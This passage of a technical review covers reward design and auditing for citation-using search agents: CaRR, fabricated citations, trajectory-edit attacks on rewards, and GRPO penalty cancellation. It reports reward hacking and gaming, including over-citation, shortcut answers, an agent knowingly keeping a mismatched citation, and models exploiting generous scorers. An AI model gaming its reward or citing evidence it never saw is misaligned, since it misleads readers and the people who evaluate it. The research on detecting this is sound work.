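The outcome score depends on whether the agent answered correctly, answered wrongly or abstained, so it doesn't distinguish between attempts in a group that all give the right answer. If half of those attempts cite P1 and P2 and the other half cite all ten passages, coverage is equal too. The penalty for over-citing then works as intended, giving the precise attempts an advantage of +1 and the over-citing ones −1.

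If the first half instead cite only P2 and miss the fact in P1, their standardised coverage and redundancy are both −1, which gives an advantage of −3 + 1 = −2. The attempts that cite everything have an advantage of +2. Training would then favour over-citation, because coverage carries three times the weight of redundancy. Citing everything therefore remains a good strategy for an agent that cannot tell which passages matter. This weighting may still be right, since a missing fact is worse than a surplus passage. The main experiments by Zhang, Fan and colleagues vary the reward for abstaining, so they do not show how much over-citation the penalty prevents.

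### Checking the chain to the answer

A reward that grades claims separately cannot tell whether they connect the question to the answer. The citation term that Zhang and colleagues add to the answer reward in *Chaining the Evidence*, called Citation-aware Rubric Rewards (CaRR), tests that connection in four steps:

1. Before training, a language model splits the question into single-hop statements, with placeholders for whatever the agent has to find. The lighthouse question becomes "E1 designed the Velmora Lighthouse" and "E1 died in E0", where E0 is the answer.
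2. An LLM judge looks in the agent's final response for a name for each placeholder. If the response never names the designer, both statements fail. The name does not have to be the right one at this stage.
3. A program extracts up to 20 cited URLs and collects what the agent saw of those pages, including search snippets and opened text. The judge decides whether this material fully supports each statement once the names are filled in.
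4. The program links supported statements that share a name, and keeps those that connect to the answer, either directly or through other supported statements.

The CaRR score is the share of all statements that pass. For a correct answer, the total reward is 0.7 plus 0.3 times the ratio of its CaRR score to the highest in the group.

Suppose that three attempts in one group all name Ines Tarrow and answer "Osmere", but cite different passages:

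| Citations | Supported statements | Connected statements | CaRR score | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 and P2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1.00 |
| P2 only | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.85 |
| P1 and P3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.70 |

In the third attempt, P1 proves that Tarrow designed the lighthouse, but the agent has cited nothing that links Tarrow to Osmere. Without the last step, the connectivity check, this attempt would have the same CaRR score as the second.

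Dividing by the group's best score weakens the test. If the best attempt in the group cites only P2, its score of 0.5 becomes 1, and it earns the full reward with half of the chain missing.

The 20-URL limit is meant to stop agents from citing huge numbers of pages. It does not prevent over-citation on a smaller scale. Because the judge reads all the cited material together, an attempt that cites all ten search results would score as well as one that cites only P1 and P2. Citing pages that the agent never saw adds no text, so it earns no credit, but it is not penalized either.

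Zhang and colleagues retrained their 4-billion-parameter agent without individual parts of the method. Accuracy on BrowseComp was 17.5% with the full reward, 16.5% without the check for names and 15.1% without the connectivity check. Training on answers alone gave 14.7%, so removing the connectivity check eliminated most of the benefit. They explain that without this check, the agent learned to find names that satisfied isolated statements but had nothing to do with the answer. Differences this small on one benchmark could be partly chance, but accuracy also fell on the three other benchmarks.

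Giving the CaRR score to wrong answers as well as correct ones lowered BrowseComp accuracy to 13.3%. When a group contained few correct attempts, some wrong ones received positive advantages, so training reinforced them.

### Results on BrowseComp

CaRR improved accuracy more when agents were tested with a limit of 128,000 tokens per attempt than with 64,000, the limit used in training. The table gives the percentage of BrowseComp questions answered correctly.

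| Training | 4B agent, 64k / 128k | 30B agent, 64k / 128k |
|---|---|---|
| Example trajectories only | 7.7 / 14.1 | 12.2 / 20.5 |
| Then reinforcement learning on answers | 12.9 / 14.7 | 16.0 / 18.9 |
| Then reinforcement learning on answers and CaRR | 13.9 / 17.5 | 17.9 / 24.8 |

With 128,000 tokens, the larger agent did slightly worse after training on answers alone than before any reinforcement learning. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to shortcuts. As training on answers went on, the agents made fewer tool calls and tended to answer from the last few clues in a question without checking the others. Agents trained with CaRR made more tool calls over time.

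To measure shortcuts, they took BrowseComp questions that all three versions of the larger agent had answered correctly and counted how many statements each version had established. These questions averaged 10.1 statements each.

| Training | Pages cited | Statements with all names given | Supported | Connected to the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example trajectories only | 3.8 | 8.0 | 6.2 | 4.5 |
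| Then answers only | 3.5 | 7.5 | 5.3 | 4.0 |
| Then answers and CaRR | 4.3 | 8.2 | 6.6 | 5.2 |

Even with CaRR, correct answers came with a connected chain for only about half of the statements, compared with about 40% after training on answers alone. Some of this advantage is unsurprising because the measurement uses the same criteria as the reward. The accuracy gains are more independent evidence. The agents cited about four pages each on average, far below the limit of 20, so they did not raise their scores by citing pages in bulk.

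One training question describes a charity, a hospital, a city and a bus station before asking who took over a scenic Canadian road in the early 1970s. The agent trained on answers alone recognised the road from the last clues and correctly answered "St. Lawrence Parks Commission". In its reasoning it guessed that the city might be Ottawa, then left the city out of its response. The agent trained with CaRR identified the city as Kingston and cited a source for each clue. It took 41 rounds, while the other agent took 21.

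The same shortcut can produce a wrong answer with a citation that looks sound. A BrowseComp question asks for the nationality of a journalist whom a certain spy had helped with a novel. The correct answer is Australian. The agent trained on answers alone could not identify the spy, so it chose the American novelist David Ignatius and cited his Wikipedia biography. The page supports the claim that Ignatius is American, but the agent had found nothing connecting him to the spy.

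The agent trained with CaRR answered this question correctly but gave one poor citation. In the question, the spy's husband revealed himself to a group of foreign officers in Asia, but on the cited page, an old acquaintance recognised him. The agent's reasoning mentions this difference and continues, "but we can cite that".

CaRR depends on the judge catching such mismatches. In a manual review of 164 statements from ten trajectories, the judge's verdicts on whether the citations supported the statement matched the human verdicts 95.1% of the time. Those trajectories came from an agent that had not yet been trained with reinforcement learning. The judge could be less reliable with an agent that has learned which weak citations the judge accepts.

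### Fake citations in models without search

Naboulsi studied whether ordinary training already teaches language models to invent sources. The models had no search tool, so every citation came from memory. Naboulsi pre-registered the study, publishing the hypotheses and planned analyses before querying the models.

The 900 questions cover US federal case law, scientific papers and medical research. A third are about well-known works, a third about obscure but real ones, and a third about works that do not exist. Twelve models answered every question, with one base model and three post-trained versions from each of three model families. A base model has learned only to continue text, while the post-trained versions have also learned to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer.

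Each checkpoint answered under four prompts, including one that only asked the question and one that also requested at least two citations. The table shows the estimated share of answers with a fabrication, meaning at least one fake citation. Answers without citations counted in the total as non-fabrications, but the analysis left out the few that cited only sources nobody could verify.

| Prompt | Base models | Post-trained models |
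|---|---|---|
| Question only | 9.0% | 34.2% |
| Request for citations | 0.8% | 73.7% |
| Change in percentage points | −8.3 | +39.5 |

The two changes differ by 47.8 points, an interaction that appeared in all three subject areas. That figure includes a correction Naboulsi added after discovering that the checking procedure had accepted some fake citations as real. Without the correction, the interaction is 33.5 points.

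Most of the base models' answers contained no citation, so their low rate does not show that they are careful. In one family, 5.3% of the base model's answers cited something, compared with 76.3% of the final version's.

Adding three more checkpoints reduced the interaction to 41.5 points. The rise in fabrication among post-trained models hardly changed, but one new base model, Qwen2.5-72B, also fabricated more when the prompt requested citations, with its rate rising from 47.8% to 71.7%. Naboulsi does not know why. The evidence that requesting citations increases fabrication in post-trained models is therefore stronger than the evidence that it reduces fabrication in base models.

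A third prompt asked for a long answer without mentioning sources, to test whether models invent more citations because they write more. Post-trained models fabricated citations in 45.5% of those answers, about 28 percentage points less than when the prompt requested citations. Under the original checking procedure, the gap was about 13 points. Length alone therefore does not explain why models fabricate more often when asked for citations.

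The fourth prompt said that admitting uncertainty was better than giving a wrong citation. Across all twelve checkpoints, 31.9% of answers to this prompt included at least one citation, compared with 67.7% when the prompt contained only the question.

The study's main prediction about training failed. Naboulsi reasoned that if models fabricate because training has rewarded it, post-training should raise the fabrication rate most on obscure questions, where a real source exists but the model probably does not remember it. The rate on those questions rose from 4.8% in base models to 56.7% in the final versions, but it rose about as steeply on questions about well-known works. With each stage of training, the odds of fabrication grew 1.09 times as much on obscure questions as on well-known ones (95% confidence interval 0.98 to 1.21). With fifteen checkpoints, the estimate was 0.93, slightly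 in the opposite direction. The larger set had an 83% chance of detecting an effect of the size Naboulsi had planned for, up from 73%, so the second result is more informative.

Plain instruction-following could explain the main result. A post-trained model asked for two citations tries to provide two, and without a search tool it may have to make them up. Two other findings fit this explanation. Most of the rise in fabrication had occurred by the end of supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example answers, before the stages that optimise for preferences or rewards. And when Naboulsi adjusted for the number of citations in each answer, the interaction's odds ratio on fifteen checkpoints fell from 6.75 to 2.28, which suggests that much of the effect came from models citing more.

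But a careless grader could still reward the habit. Naboulsi trained a simple scorer on surface features of citations, with no information about which sources existed. On pairs of answers from a model family left out of training, it scored the post-trained model's answer above the base model's 85.8% of the time. The figure fell to 78.8% for pairs whose citation counts differed by no more than one. In many of those pairs, one answer still has a single citation and the other has none, so the scorer may mostly be rewarding quantity.

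The scorer shows that such a reward would favour fabricated citations, but it doesn't show that such a reward caused the fabrications in the models tested. This could be tested directly by training two copies of the same model, one with a reward that counts citations and the other with a reward that checks them, and comparing how often each copy invents a source.

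## Testing a reward by editing saved trajectories

Training an agent is a slow and expensive way to find out what its reward encourages. Liu and colleagues test the reward first, by adding one fault to a logged trajectory and computing a margin:

margin = reward of the edited trajectory − reward of the original

The edit succeeds if the margin is zero or more. The attack success rate therefore measures how the scorer rates edited trajectories, not how often agents commit the fault.

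### The reward and the edits

The reward that they audited, R₀, has seven terms:

R₀ = 1.15a + 1.05g + 0.30c − 0.04t − 0.80v − 0.55h − 0.004ℓ

Here a is the quality of the answer, g is how well the citations are grounded, and c is whether the output meets its constraints. The reward falls with tool cost t, the number of invalid actions v and length ℓ. The last term, h, is the share of seven warning flags that are on. The flags include searching too little, repeating a query, citing a passage that no search returned, citing one that does not exist, and citing one that the benchmark's annotators did not mark as support. Each flag lowers the reward by 0.55 ÷ 7, or about 0.079, which is small compared with the 1.05 available for grounding.

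Three simple detectors each look for one fault, and each can add a larger penalty on top of R₀:

| Fault | Edit that creates it | Added penalty |
|---|---|---|
| An answer with no search | Delete every search and its results, keeping the answer and citations | 1.6 |
| An unretrieved citation | Replace a citation with a real passage that no search returned | 1.2 |
| A fabricated citation | Replace a citation with an identifier that is not in the collection | 1.0 |

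Liu and colleagues call the second edit "citation laundering", but other papers use that term for different things, so "citation swap" is clearer here. The second detector, the proof of retrieval, needs only the log and the list of passages.

To choose the replacement for a citation swap, the auditor uses a program that ranks up to eight unretrieved passages by how many words they share with the question and the agent's answer. The program has no access to the reference answer or the annotators' labels. Liu and colleagues report one success rate for the top-ranked passage and another for the worst case, in which the auditor scores every candidate swap and keeps the one with the highest reward.

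A trajectory is eligible only if the edit switches on the detectors it targets and leaves the others unchanged. This excludes trajectories that already had the fault, which could otherwise make a weak reward look safe. Deleting the searches targets two detectors, because the citations remain but E, the set of retrieved passages, is empty.

The main test used 800 logged trajectories from Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters. They cover 200 questions each from HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue. Each MuSiQue question appears twice, with different limits on how many passages a search returns. Of the 600 distinct questions, 593 were eligible for all three edits, and the rates below are shares of those 593.

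### Which edits succeed

| Reward | Searches deleted | Citation swap, top-ranked / worst case | Fabricated citation | Mean margin, worst-case swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 100% | 100% / 100% | 100% | 0 |
| R₀ | 0% | 4.30% / 6.66% | 0% | −0.489 |
| R₀ + unretrieved-citation penalty | 0% | 0% / 0% | 0% | −1.689 |
| R₀ + all three penalties | 0% | 0% / 0% | 0% | −1.689 |
| Full reward, with further penalties | 0% | 1.69% / 3.37% | 0% | −2.132 |

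None of the edits changes the answer, so an answer-only reward such as Search-R1's always gives the original and edited trajectories the same score. If the reward also includes a small penalty for tool use, deleting the agent's searches raises the score.

R₀ correctly penalises that edit. Deleting the searches reduces the penalty for tool use, but it also triggers two of the seven flags, which together lower the reward by about 0.157. In every eligible case, this reduction was larger than the gain from using fewer tools. R₀ also penalised every fabricated citation, presumably because a passage that does not exist cannot improve the grounding score.

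A real passage can improve it, as in the lighthouse example. Suppose the agent's searches return only P1 and the ferry timetable, P3. The agent guesses "Osmere" and cites both passages. The ranking program might put P4 first because it mentions Osmere and lighthouses. Swapping P3 for P4 doesn't change the grounding score but switches on the flag for an unretrieved citation, so the margin is about −0.079 and the edit fails.

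P2, which states that Tarrow died in Osmere, might be further down the list. If swapping in P2 raises the grounding score from 0.5 to 1, the reward rises by 1.05 × 0.5 = 0.525. The flag for an unretrieved citation turns on, but the flag for citing an unannotated passage turns off, so h does not change and the margin is +0.525. The new citation is better for a reader, who can now check the claim, but it credits the agent with evidence it never saw.

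Liu and colleagues' results fit this account. When they chose replacement passages by shared words, R₀ scored the edited version higher in 7.32% of cases. With randomly drawn passages, which seldom support the answer, the rate was only 0.84%.

The swaps can be stopped by giving more weight to the existing check for unretrieved citations. With an extra penalty of 1.2 for failing that check, no swap succeeded. Adding the penalties for missing searches and fabricated citations changed nothing because R₀ already rejected those edits. When Liu and colleagues tried all eight combinations of the three penalties, the swaps stopped whenever the unretrieved-citation penalty was included, and the worst-case rate stayed at 6.66% otherwise.

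The size of the penalty also matters. A penalty of 0.3 left a worst-case rate of 4.0%, and 0.6 left 3.2%. The largest gain from any swap under R₀ was 0.81375, so any penalty above that would have rejected every swap in this set. The researchers fixed the penalty of 1.2 in advance but calculated the largest gain afterwards, and a new set of trajectories could contain a larger one.

Counting ties as successes affects how other rewards would do on the same test. CaRR, the citation reward from Zhang and colleagues, neither credits nor penalises citing an unread page. If the edit replaces a useless page, such as the ferry timetable, with an unread one, the score stays the same and the edit counts as a success.

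### How much a rate of zero proves

Seeing no successes in 593 questions does not show that the true rate is zero. If an edit succeeds at a true rate π, and the questions are independent, the chance of seeing no success in n questions is (1 − π)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of π that makes this chance exactly 5%:

(1 − π)⁵⁹³ = 0.05, so π = 1 − 0.05^(1/593) ≈ 0.0050

If the true rate were above 0.50%, the test would have produced at least one success more than 95% of the time. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* (Carter and Woolson, 2004) derives the same formula for small drug trials in which no patient has a side effect, and warns against concluding that the treatment is harmless. An auditor would need about 3,000 questions without a success to lower the bound to 0.1%.

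The bound also assumes that new cases resemble the tested ones. A different way of choosing passages could find swaps that this one missed. Ray (2026), in *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, makes this point about a related method, which feeds deliberately wrong outputs to the programs that grade mathematics, code and tool calls. If a strict grader makes no errors, that result holds only "on the generated cases". In one of Ray's examples, a validator for structured data accepted none of 80 faulty tool calls, but only because it could not parse any of them, so the zero means very little. Liu and colleagues' eligibility rule guards against a similar mistake by counting only edits that created the intended fault.

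### Other passages and other models

Liu and colleagues repeated the citation swap with BM25, a standard formula for ranking documents by matching words. The top-ranked passage succeeded against R₀ in 4.38% of cases, close to the original 4.30%. The worst-case rate depended on how many passages the auditor could try:

| Passages tried | Worst-case success against R₀ |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4.38% |
| 2 | 6.41% |
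| 4 | 9.78% |
| 8 | 12.48% |
| 16 | 13.74% |

A worst-case rate is therefore hard to interpret without the number of attempts. The choice of trajectory mattered less. Each question had eight saved trajectories, and the auditors could pick the first, a random one, the one with the highest reward, or all eight. The top-ranked swap succeeded in 3.96% to 4.68% of cases under these rules. The stronger penalty reduced all these rates to zero.

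The audit then covered 1,000 logged HotpotQA trajectories from each of four models (Qwen3 1.7B, 8B and 14B, and Llama 3 8B), of which 3,829 in total were eligible. The worst-case swap succeeded against R₀ in 13.69% of cases overall, ranging from 10.57% to 19.60% by model. It again never succeeded against the stronger penalty, with an upper bound on the success rate of 0.30% to 0.33% for each model. This is good evidence that the weakness comes from the reward rather than from one model's habits. However, all the trajectories come from a single benchmark, and the audit did not test replacements chosen by a language model or by semantic search.

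### Why adding penalties can weaken a reward

The full reward contains all three added penalties and several others. It has the most negative mean margin in the table, but 3.37% of worst-case swaps succeed against it, compared with none against R₀ with a single extra penalty.

In one saved MuSiQue trajectory, the agent had cited a passage that the annotators had not marked as support. The auditor replaced it with a real passage that the agent had never retrieved, and left the answer and the searches unchanged.

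| Reward | Change to the margin | Margin | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| R₀ | | +0.81375 | Edit succeeds |
| R₀ + unretrieved-citation penalty | −1.2 | −0.38625 | Edit fails |
| Full reward | +0.8 | +0.41375 | Edit succeeds |

The full reward subtracts 0.8 from any trajectory that cites an unannotated passage. The swap removed that penalty from the original trajectory but added one of 1.2 for the new fault. The net loss of 0.4 was smaller than the gain of 0.81375 under R₀, so the edit still raised the reward. The lighthouse swap follows the same pattern, going from +0.525 to −0.675 with the new penalty, then to +0.125 when the old one is removed.

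In general, each penalty contributes

−λ × (detector after the edit − detector before the edit)

to the margin, where λ is the size of the penalty and the detector is 1 or 0. If the edit switches the detector on, the contribution is negative and the reward becomes harder to exploit. If the edit switches it off, the contribution is positive. Adding penalties can only strengthen a reward against a set of edits if none of those edits switches off a fault that the original already had. Real trajectories often have such faults.

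The counts support this explanation. The worst-case swap succeeded against the full reward 13.92% of the time when the original had incurred the 0.8 penalty, and 0.22% of the time when it had not. Every successful swap in the first group removed the penalty.

The penalty for unannotated passages also affected trajectories that followed the basic rules. Liu and colleagues selected trajectories with a valid answer, between one and five searches, no near-duplicate queries, and citations that all appeared in the search results. The full reward left only 74.45% of them unpenalised, mostly because of this penalty. It assumes that the benchmark's labels list every passage that could support the answer, so it can penalise an agent for finding good evidence that the annotators never saw. The single added penalty affected none of these trajectories, but this was guaranteed, because the selection rules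 already required every cited passage to have been retrieved.

### Training with the stronger check

To test whether the repaired reward trains a better agent, Liu and colleagues trained one agent with R₀ and another with R₀ plus the 1.2 penalty. Both started from the same model and saw the same questions in the same order, with the same random seed. Each run stopped after about 5 million generated tokens and 912 updates.

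They tested both agents on 256 new questions from each benchmark. The table gives the second agent's result minus the first's, in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals.

| | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | +3.52 (0.39 to 6.64) | +1.56 (−1.95 to 5.08) | −0.78 (−3.52 to 1.95) |
| Citation precision | +2.47 (0.13 to 4.95) | +1.43 (−1.30 to 4.36) | +2.15 (−0.78 to 5.08) |
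| Unsupported citations | 0.00 (−2.34 to 2.34) | −1.95 (−5.08 to 1.17) | −3.12 (−6.25 to −0.39) |
| Swap success against R₀ | −0.39 (−1.56 to 0.78) | −2.73 (−5.08 to −0.39) | −2.34 (−4.69 to −0.39) |
| Passes the accuracy test | Yes | Yes | No |

Liu and colleagues tested whether the stronger check could have made the agent noticeably less accurate. They decided beforehand that the lower end of the exact-match interval had to be above −2 points. It was −1.95 on 2WikiMultiHopQA, which narrowly passes, and −3.52 on MuSiQue, which fails. The MuSiQue sample was too small to rule out a loss of more than 2 points. The estimated loss was just two questions out of 256, so the failure doesn't show that accuracy fell.

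On average across the three benchmarks, citation precision rose by 2.02 points, the share of annotated evidence that the agent cited rose by 1.46 points, and unsupported citations fell by 1.69 points. These averages were similar when each agent answered every question four more times with some randomness.

The swap success row shows how often making the top-ranked citation swap in each agent's new trajectories raises their R₀ score. On 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue, swaps raised the score for fewer of the second agent's trajectories. R₀ scores both agents, so the difference comes from the trajectories. An agent that already cites the right passages leaves less for a swap to improve, which would fit the rise in citation precision. On HotpotQA, the agents differ by one question.

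None of this shows that the penalty reduced the fault it targets. In 3,840 test trajectories, the agent trained with R₀ never cited an unretrieved passage, which left little room for improvement. The agent trained with the extra penalty cited unretrieved passages in seven trajectories, too few to conclude that the penalty backfired.

### Why the penalty taught so little

During training, the second agent produced 58,368 trajectories, in groups of eight attempts at the same question. Only 18 of them, or 0.03%, contained an unretrieved citation. Those 18 were in seven of the 7,296 groups, and in two of the seven the penalty had no effect on training.

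GRPO can erase a penalty in this way because it compares each attempt only with the others in its group. Write r for an attempt's reward before the penalty, and let f be 1 if the attempt contains an unretrieved citation and 0 if it does not. After the program subtracts the group's mean, what remains is

(r − mean of r) − 1.2 × (f − mean of f)

If all eight attempts have the fault, f and its mean are both 1, so the second part is zero and remains zero after dividing by the standard deviation.

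Suppose that eight attempts at the lighthouse question earn 2 for each of four right answers and 1 for each of four wrong ones. The effect of the penalty depends on which attempts have the fault:

| Attempts with the fault | Rewards after the penalty | Advantages |
|---|---|---|
| None | Right 2, wrong 1 | Right +1, wrong −1 |
| All eight | Right 0.8, wrong −0.2 | Right +1, wrong −1 |
| One of the right ones | That one 0.8, other right ones 2, wrong 1 | That one −1.08, other right ones +1.28, wrong −0.69 |
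| The four wrong ones | Right 2, wrong −0.2 | Right +1, wrong −1 |

When one correct attempt has the fault, the penalty lowers that attempt's advantage from +1 to −1.08, so training makes the attempt less likely. When all eight attempts have the fault, the penalty doesn't change what the agent learns, so GRPO cannot correct it. The fault can therefore become harder to remove as it becomes more common.

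The last row shows that a penalty can also have no effect when only some attempts have the fault. The penalty widens the reward gap between wrong and right answers, but dividing by the larger standard deviation gives the same advantages as before. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes this effect for rewards with several parts. With two attempts per question, for example, total rewards of 0 and 1 produce the same advantages as 0 and 2.

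Liu, Cui and colleagues, who ran the audit, attribute the cancellation in both groups to a fault that all eight attempts in each group shared. The counts rule this out for at least one of the two. Each of the five groups where the penalty had an effect contained at least one flagged trajectory, which leaves at most 13 flagged trajectories for the other two groups, and flagging every attempt in both would take 16. The fourth row of the table could explain the remaining group, but only if rewards take exactly two values, which the length term in R₀ makes unlikely.

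The known remedies deal with different parts of the problem:

- *DAPO* (2025) discards groups in which every answer is right or every answer is wrong, and samples new ones. This does not help with a shared fault, because a group with four right answers and four wrong ones passes the filter even if all eight attempts have the fault.
- GDPO standardises each part of the reward separately before adding them. That would restore the penalty in the last row of the table, where the fault and the wrong answers coincide. If all eight attempts have the fault, the separate penalty still has no variation and still disappears.
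- Scoring each attempt against a fixed standard avoids the comparison altogether. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) notes that such a method can still update the model when all attempts in a group earn the same reward.

The same difficulty appears outside search. *Learning Spatiotemporal Sensitivity in Video LLMs via Counterfactual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examines training methods that show a model an altered video and use the result as a bonus in the reward for its answers about the real one. If the bonus multiplies the reward for every correct answer in the group by the same factor, standardising the rewards removes it. The paper's solution is to have the model also answer questions about the altered video and to score those answers individually.

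The fault was so rare that the improvements in citation quality are also hard to explain. The extra penalty changed the advantages in five groups out of 7,296, which seems too few to teach an agent to cite better passages. A small early difference can make two training runs diverge, because every later attempt comes from a slightly different model. Liu and colleagues trained only one agent with each reward, and their confidence intervals account for the choice of test questions but not for variation between training runs. The second agent may therefore have cited better by chance. Repeating the training with several random seeds would show whether the improvement is real.

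### When a flaw in the scorer becomes a habit

Other studies have followed a flawed reward from an audit through to training, and they suggest why this flaw had so little effect.

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) uses small programs that allow or block an action based on ten features, such as the user's role. A model has to explain a decision by citing the features that caused it. Because there are only 124,416 possible combinations of features, a computer can work out which features mattered and score every explanation exactly. The researchers then replaced this exact score with cruder ones and trained a 4-billion-parameter model on each.

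Before training, they measured how often each scorer preferred the worse of two explanations, counting a tie as half an error. An answer-only scorer had an error rate of 50.4%. Under Liu and colleagues' convention, each of its ties would count as a full success for the attacker, so the same kind of inability to tell a pair apart is reported as about 50% in one study and 100% in the other.

| Reward used in training | Prefers the worse explanation | True score, before → after | What happened |
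|---|---|---|---|
| Exact score | 0% | 0.731 → 0.871 | The model improved |
| Whether the cited features are enough to settle the decision | 20.8% | 0.731 → 0.667 | The model cited more and more features |
| Answer only | 50.4% | 0.731 → 0.714 | 137 of 150 updates taught nothing |

The second reward cannot detect surplus features, and the model learned to exploit this during training. One late explanation cited eight features when three settled the decision, which is over-citation in another setting. By then, the model's reward had reached 0.940. The answer-only scorer had a much higher error rate but did less damage, because every attempt soon received the maximum reward and the advantages fell to zero. An audit's error rate is therefore not enough to predict the harm. Arunkumar and colleagues predicted the kind of failure by combining the error rate with whether the scorer errs by being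 too generous and how often its reward reaches the maximum in a short trial run. They could not explain why the size of the damage varied between repetitions.

They conclude that a model exploits a generous scorer when it can produce the behaviour that the scorer overrates. Citing an extra feature is easy. Making an unretrieved citation in Liu and colleagues' setting is harder, because the agent has to produce the identifier of a real passage it has never seen, and the passage usually has to be relevant for the agent to gain from citing it. The auditor's program can search the whole collection for such a passage, whereas the agent would have to guess.

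An audit can sample what the model already does. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, did this for programming tasks whose tests sometimes pass incorrect code. Before training, Zhang had the model write 16 solutions per task and counted those that passed the original tests but failed a much larger set. This count predicted fairly well which tasks would reward incorrect code during training (rank correlation 0.80).

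Yet the final harm was small. Zhang trained five models with the original tests and five with the larger set, and the second group solved only 0.20 percentage points more of the held-out tasks, with a 95% upper bound of 0.75 points. The share of reward going to incorrect code was already at its usual level in the first few updates and did not grow, so the models seem to have been repeating old mistakes rather than learning to exploit the tests. The models were small and the training runs were short, and longer runs might give different results.

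Developers could make a similar count for search agents with little effort by sampling a few thousand trajectories from an untrained agent. If they find almost no unretrieved citations, a heavier penalty for such citations will almost never apply. It could still be worth adding as a safeguard, since in the audit, picking the best of eight saved attempts with the stronger reward gave the same accuracy and citation quality as picking with R₀.

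### Citations on the open web

Liu and colleagues' detectors are exact because the agents cite passages from a fixed collection by identifier. On the open web, an agent may cite a source by title or by a slightly different address, and a program has to determine whether the citation matches a source in the log.

*How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes one such case, in which an agent running on the model MiniMax-M3 wrote a report comparing companies' environmental and social ratings. The agent cited a page on Volkswagen's website as the "primary source" for six ratings that the comparison depended on heavily. The log contains no attempt to open that page. The agent had tried two other Volkswagen addresses, and both failed.

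Proof of retrieval would flag this citation if E contains only pages the agent opened, but might not if E also includes everything a search listed. The figures may have come from a search result's summary or from the model's memory. Whether the citation is unretrieved or fabricated depends on whether the page exists, which the log does not show.

### Retrieved passages that do not support the answer

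Proof of retrieval does not test whether a cited passage supports the answer, so an agent can pass even by citing P5, the planted passage, once a search has returned it. One of Liu and colleagues' edits replaces a citation with a retrieved but unannotated passage, and answer-only rewards accepted it every time. But that edit relies on the benchmark's incomplete labels, so it does not directly test whether a passage supports the answer.

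Zhao, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents*, treat retrieval as the first of several checks. Their judge stops at the first one that fails:

1. Does a central claim cite a relevant document that is among those retrieved?
2. Do at least two cited sources support the claim?
3. Do those sources trace back to independent origins?
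4. Does the answer notice any conflict between the retrieved sources?
5. If the sources agree, does the answer claim no more and no less than they do? If they conflict, does it say which source claims what?
6. If they conflict, does the answer weigh them sensibly, for example by authority and date?

An answer that fails one of these steps receives that step's number as its score, and one that passes them all receives 7. The later steps catch faults that proof of retrieval does not rule out. The researchers applied the checks to 256 answers from Tencent's search assistant Yuanbao that had already passed a correctness test. Only 23 failed the first step, but another 85, a third of the total, failed the third because they cited several pages derived from one source.

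They then trained an agent to write answers from a fixed set of documents, using a 4-billion-parameter judge as the only reward. The agent's average score from a separate, larger judge rose from 2.83 to 4.19. The agent did not search, and the reward did not measure whether the answer was correct.

Scores on such a scale could also rise because the agent is gaming it. For some questions, every supporting document goes back to the same original, so no honest answer can score above 3. Zhao, Hao and colleagues therefore examined those questions separately. If an answer to one of them scores 4 or more, either the judge has made a mistake or the agent has learned to present copies of one source as independent confirmation.

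## Questions that can be answered without following the evidence

On some questions, an agent can give a correct answer with a sound citation without following the evidence from one document to the next. The model may already remember the answer, or the question and the supplied passages may let it skip a step. Such questions test search ability very little, however strictly a grader checks the citations.

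### Answers the model already remembers

The simplest way to test whether a model can answer from memory is to ask it the questions without a search tool. *Think Big, Search Small* (2026) did this with its 3,869 evaluation questions. DeepSeek scored 36.65% on exact match and Qwen3-32B scored 18.58%. The paper therefore used Qwen3-32B to write the answers in its experiments, so that a better score would be more likely to reflect better searching.

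*LiveBrowseComp* ran the same closed-book test on BrowseComp, its Chinese counterpart and two other difficult benchmarks. Each model had four attempts at a question and got credit if any was right. Scores ranged from 20.4% to 62.0%. MiniMax M2.5 reached 44.5% on BrowseComp.

A closed-book score shows what a model could answer from memory, but the model might still use the evidence when it has tools. A second test keeps the search tool but removes the documents that support the answer. This requires a fixed collection with the supporting documents already labelled, such as BrowseComp-Plus. Chen and colleagues labelled an average of 6.1 supporting documents per question, 2.9 of which contain the answer, and added about 76 that do not help. To find the unhelpful ones, they had GPT-4o split each question into about seven smaller queries and collected web results for each, so these documents often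 match part of the question.

Chen and colleagues also gave GPT-4.1 all the supporting documents at once. It answered 93.49% of the questions correctly, compared with 14.58% when it had to find the documents with a keyword search. This model therefore had much more trouble finding the evidence than reading it.

*LiveBrowseComp* removed the supporting documents and let six models search what was left. The table gives the percentage of questions each model answered correctly at least once in four attempts.

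| Model | Closed-book | Search without the supporting documents |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 44.5 | 8.0 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 25.5 | 2.3 |
| GLM 5.1 | 23.3 | 9.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 22.5 | 7.0 |
| GLM 5.0 | 21.3 | 7.4 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 19.7 | 2.8 |
| Average | 26.1 | 6.2 |

Every model did worse with a useless search tool than with none. The paper attributes this to agents using search mainly to confirm their own guesses, and abandoning a correct guess when they find no confirmation.

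Differences between the prompts may account for some of the drop. The closed-book prompt instructs the model to commit to its best answer and make an educated guess when uncertain, while the default search prompt requires cross-checked evidence and discourages unsupported speculation. An agent that declines to guess under the search prompt counts as wrong, although declining is reasonable when the evidence is missing. The remaining documents may also have led agents to wrong answers. Repeating the blocked search with the closed-book prompt's instruction to guess would help separate these explanations.

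The third test traces where the key information in each query first appeared. A query for Tarrow comes from retrieved text if the agent has already read the name in P1, while a query for "Osmere" comes from the model if no passage has yet mentioned the town. More than half of each model's queries came from the model itself, and the share passed 60% in later rounds. When a search returned evidence for the answer, that evidence appeared in the agent's reasoning or final answer within the next three rounds only 24.7% to 32.2% of the time.

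A query that comes from the model may be a sensible inference from what it has read rather than a memory. The low rate of use may also partly reflect documents that repeated a fact the agent already had, since most questions have several supporting documents.

### A benchmark of facts less than 90 days old

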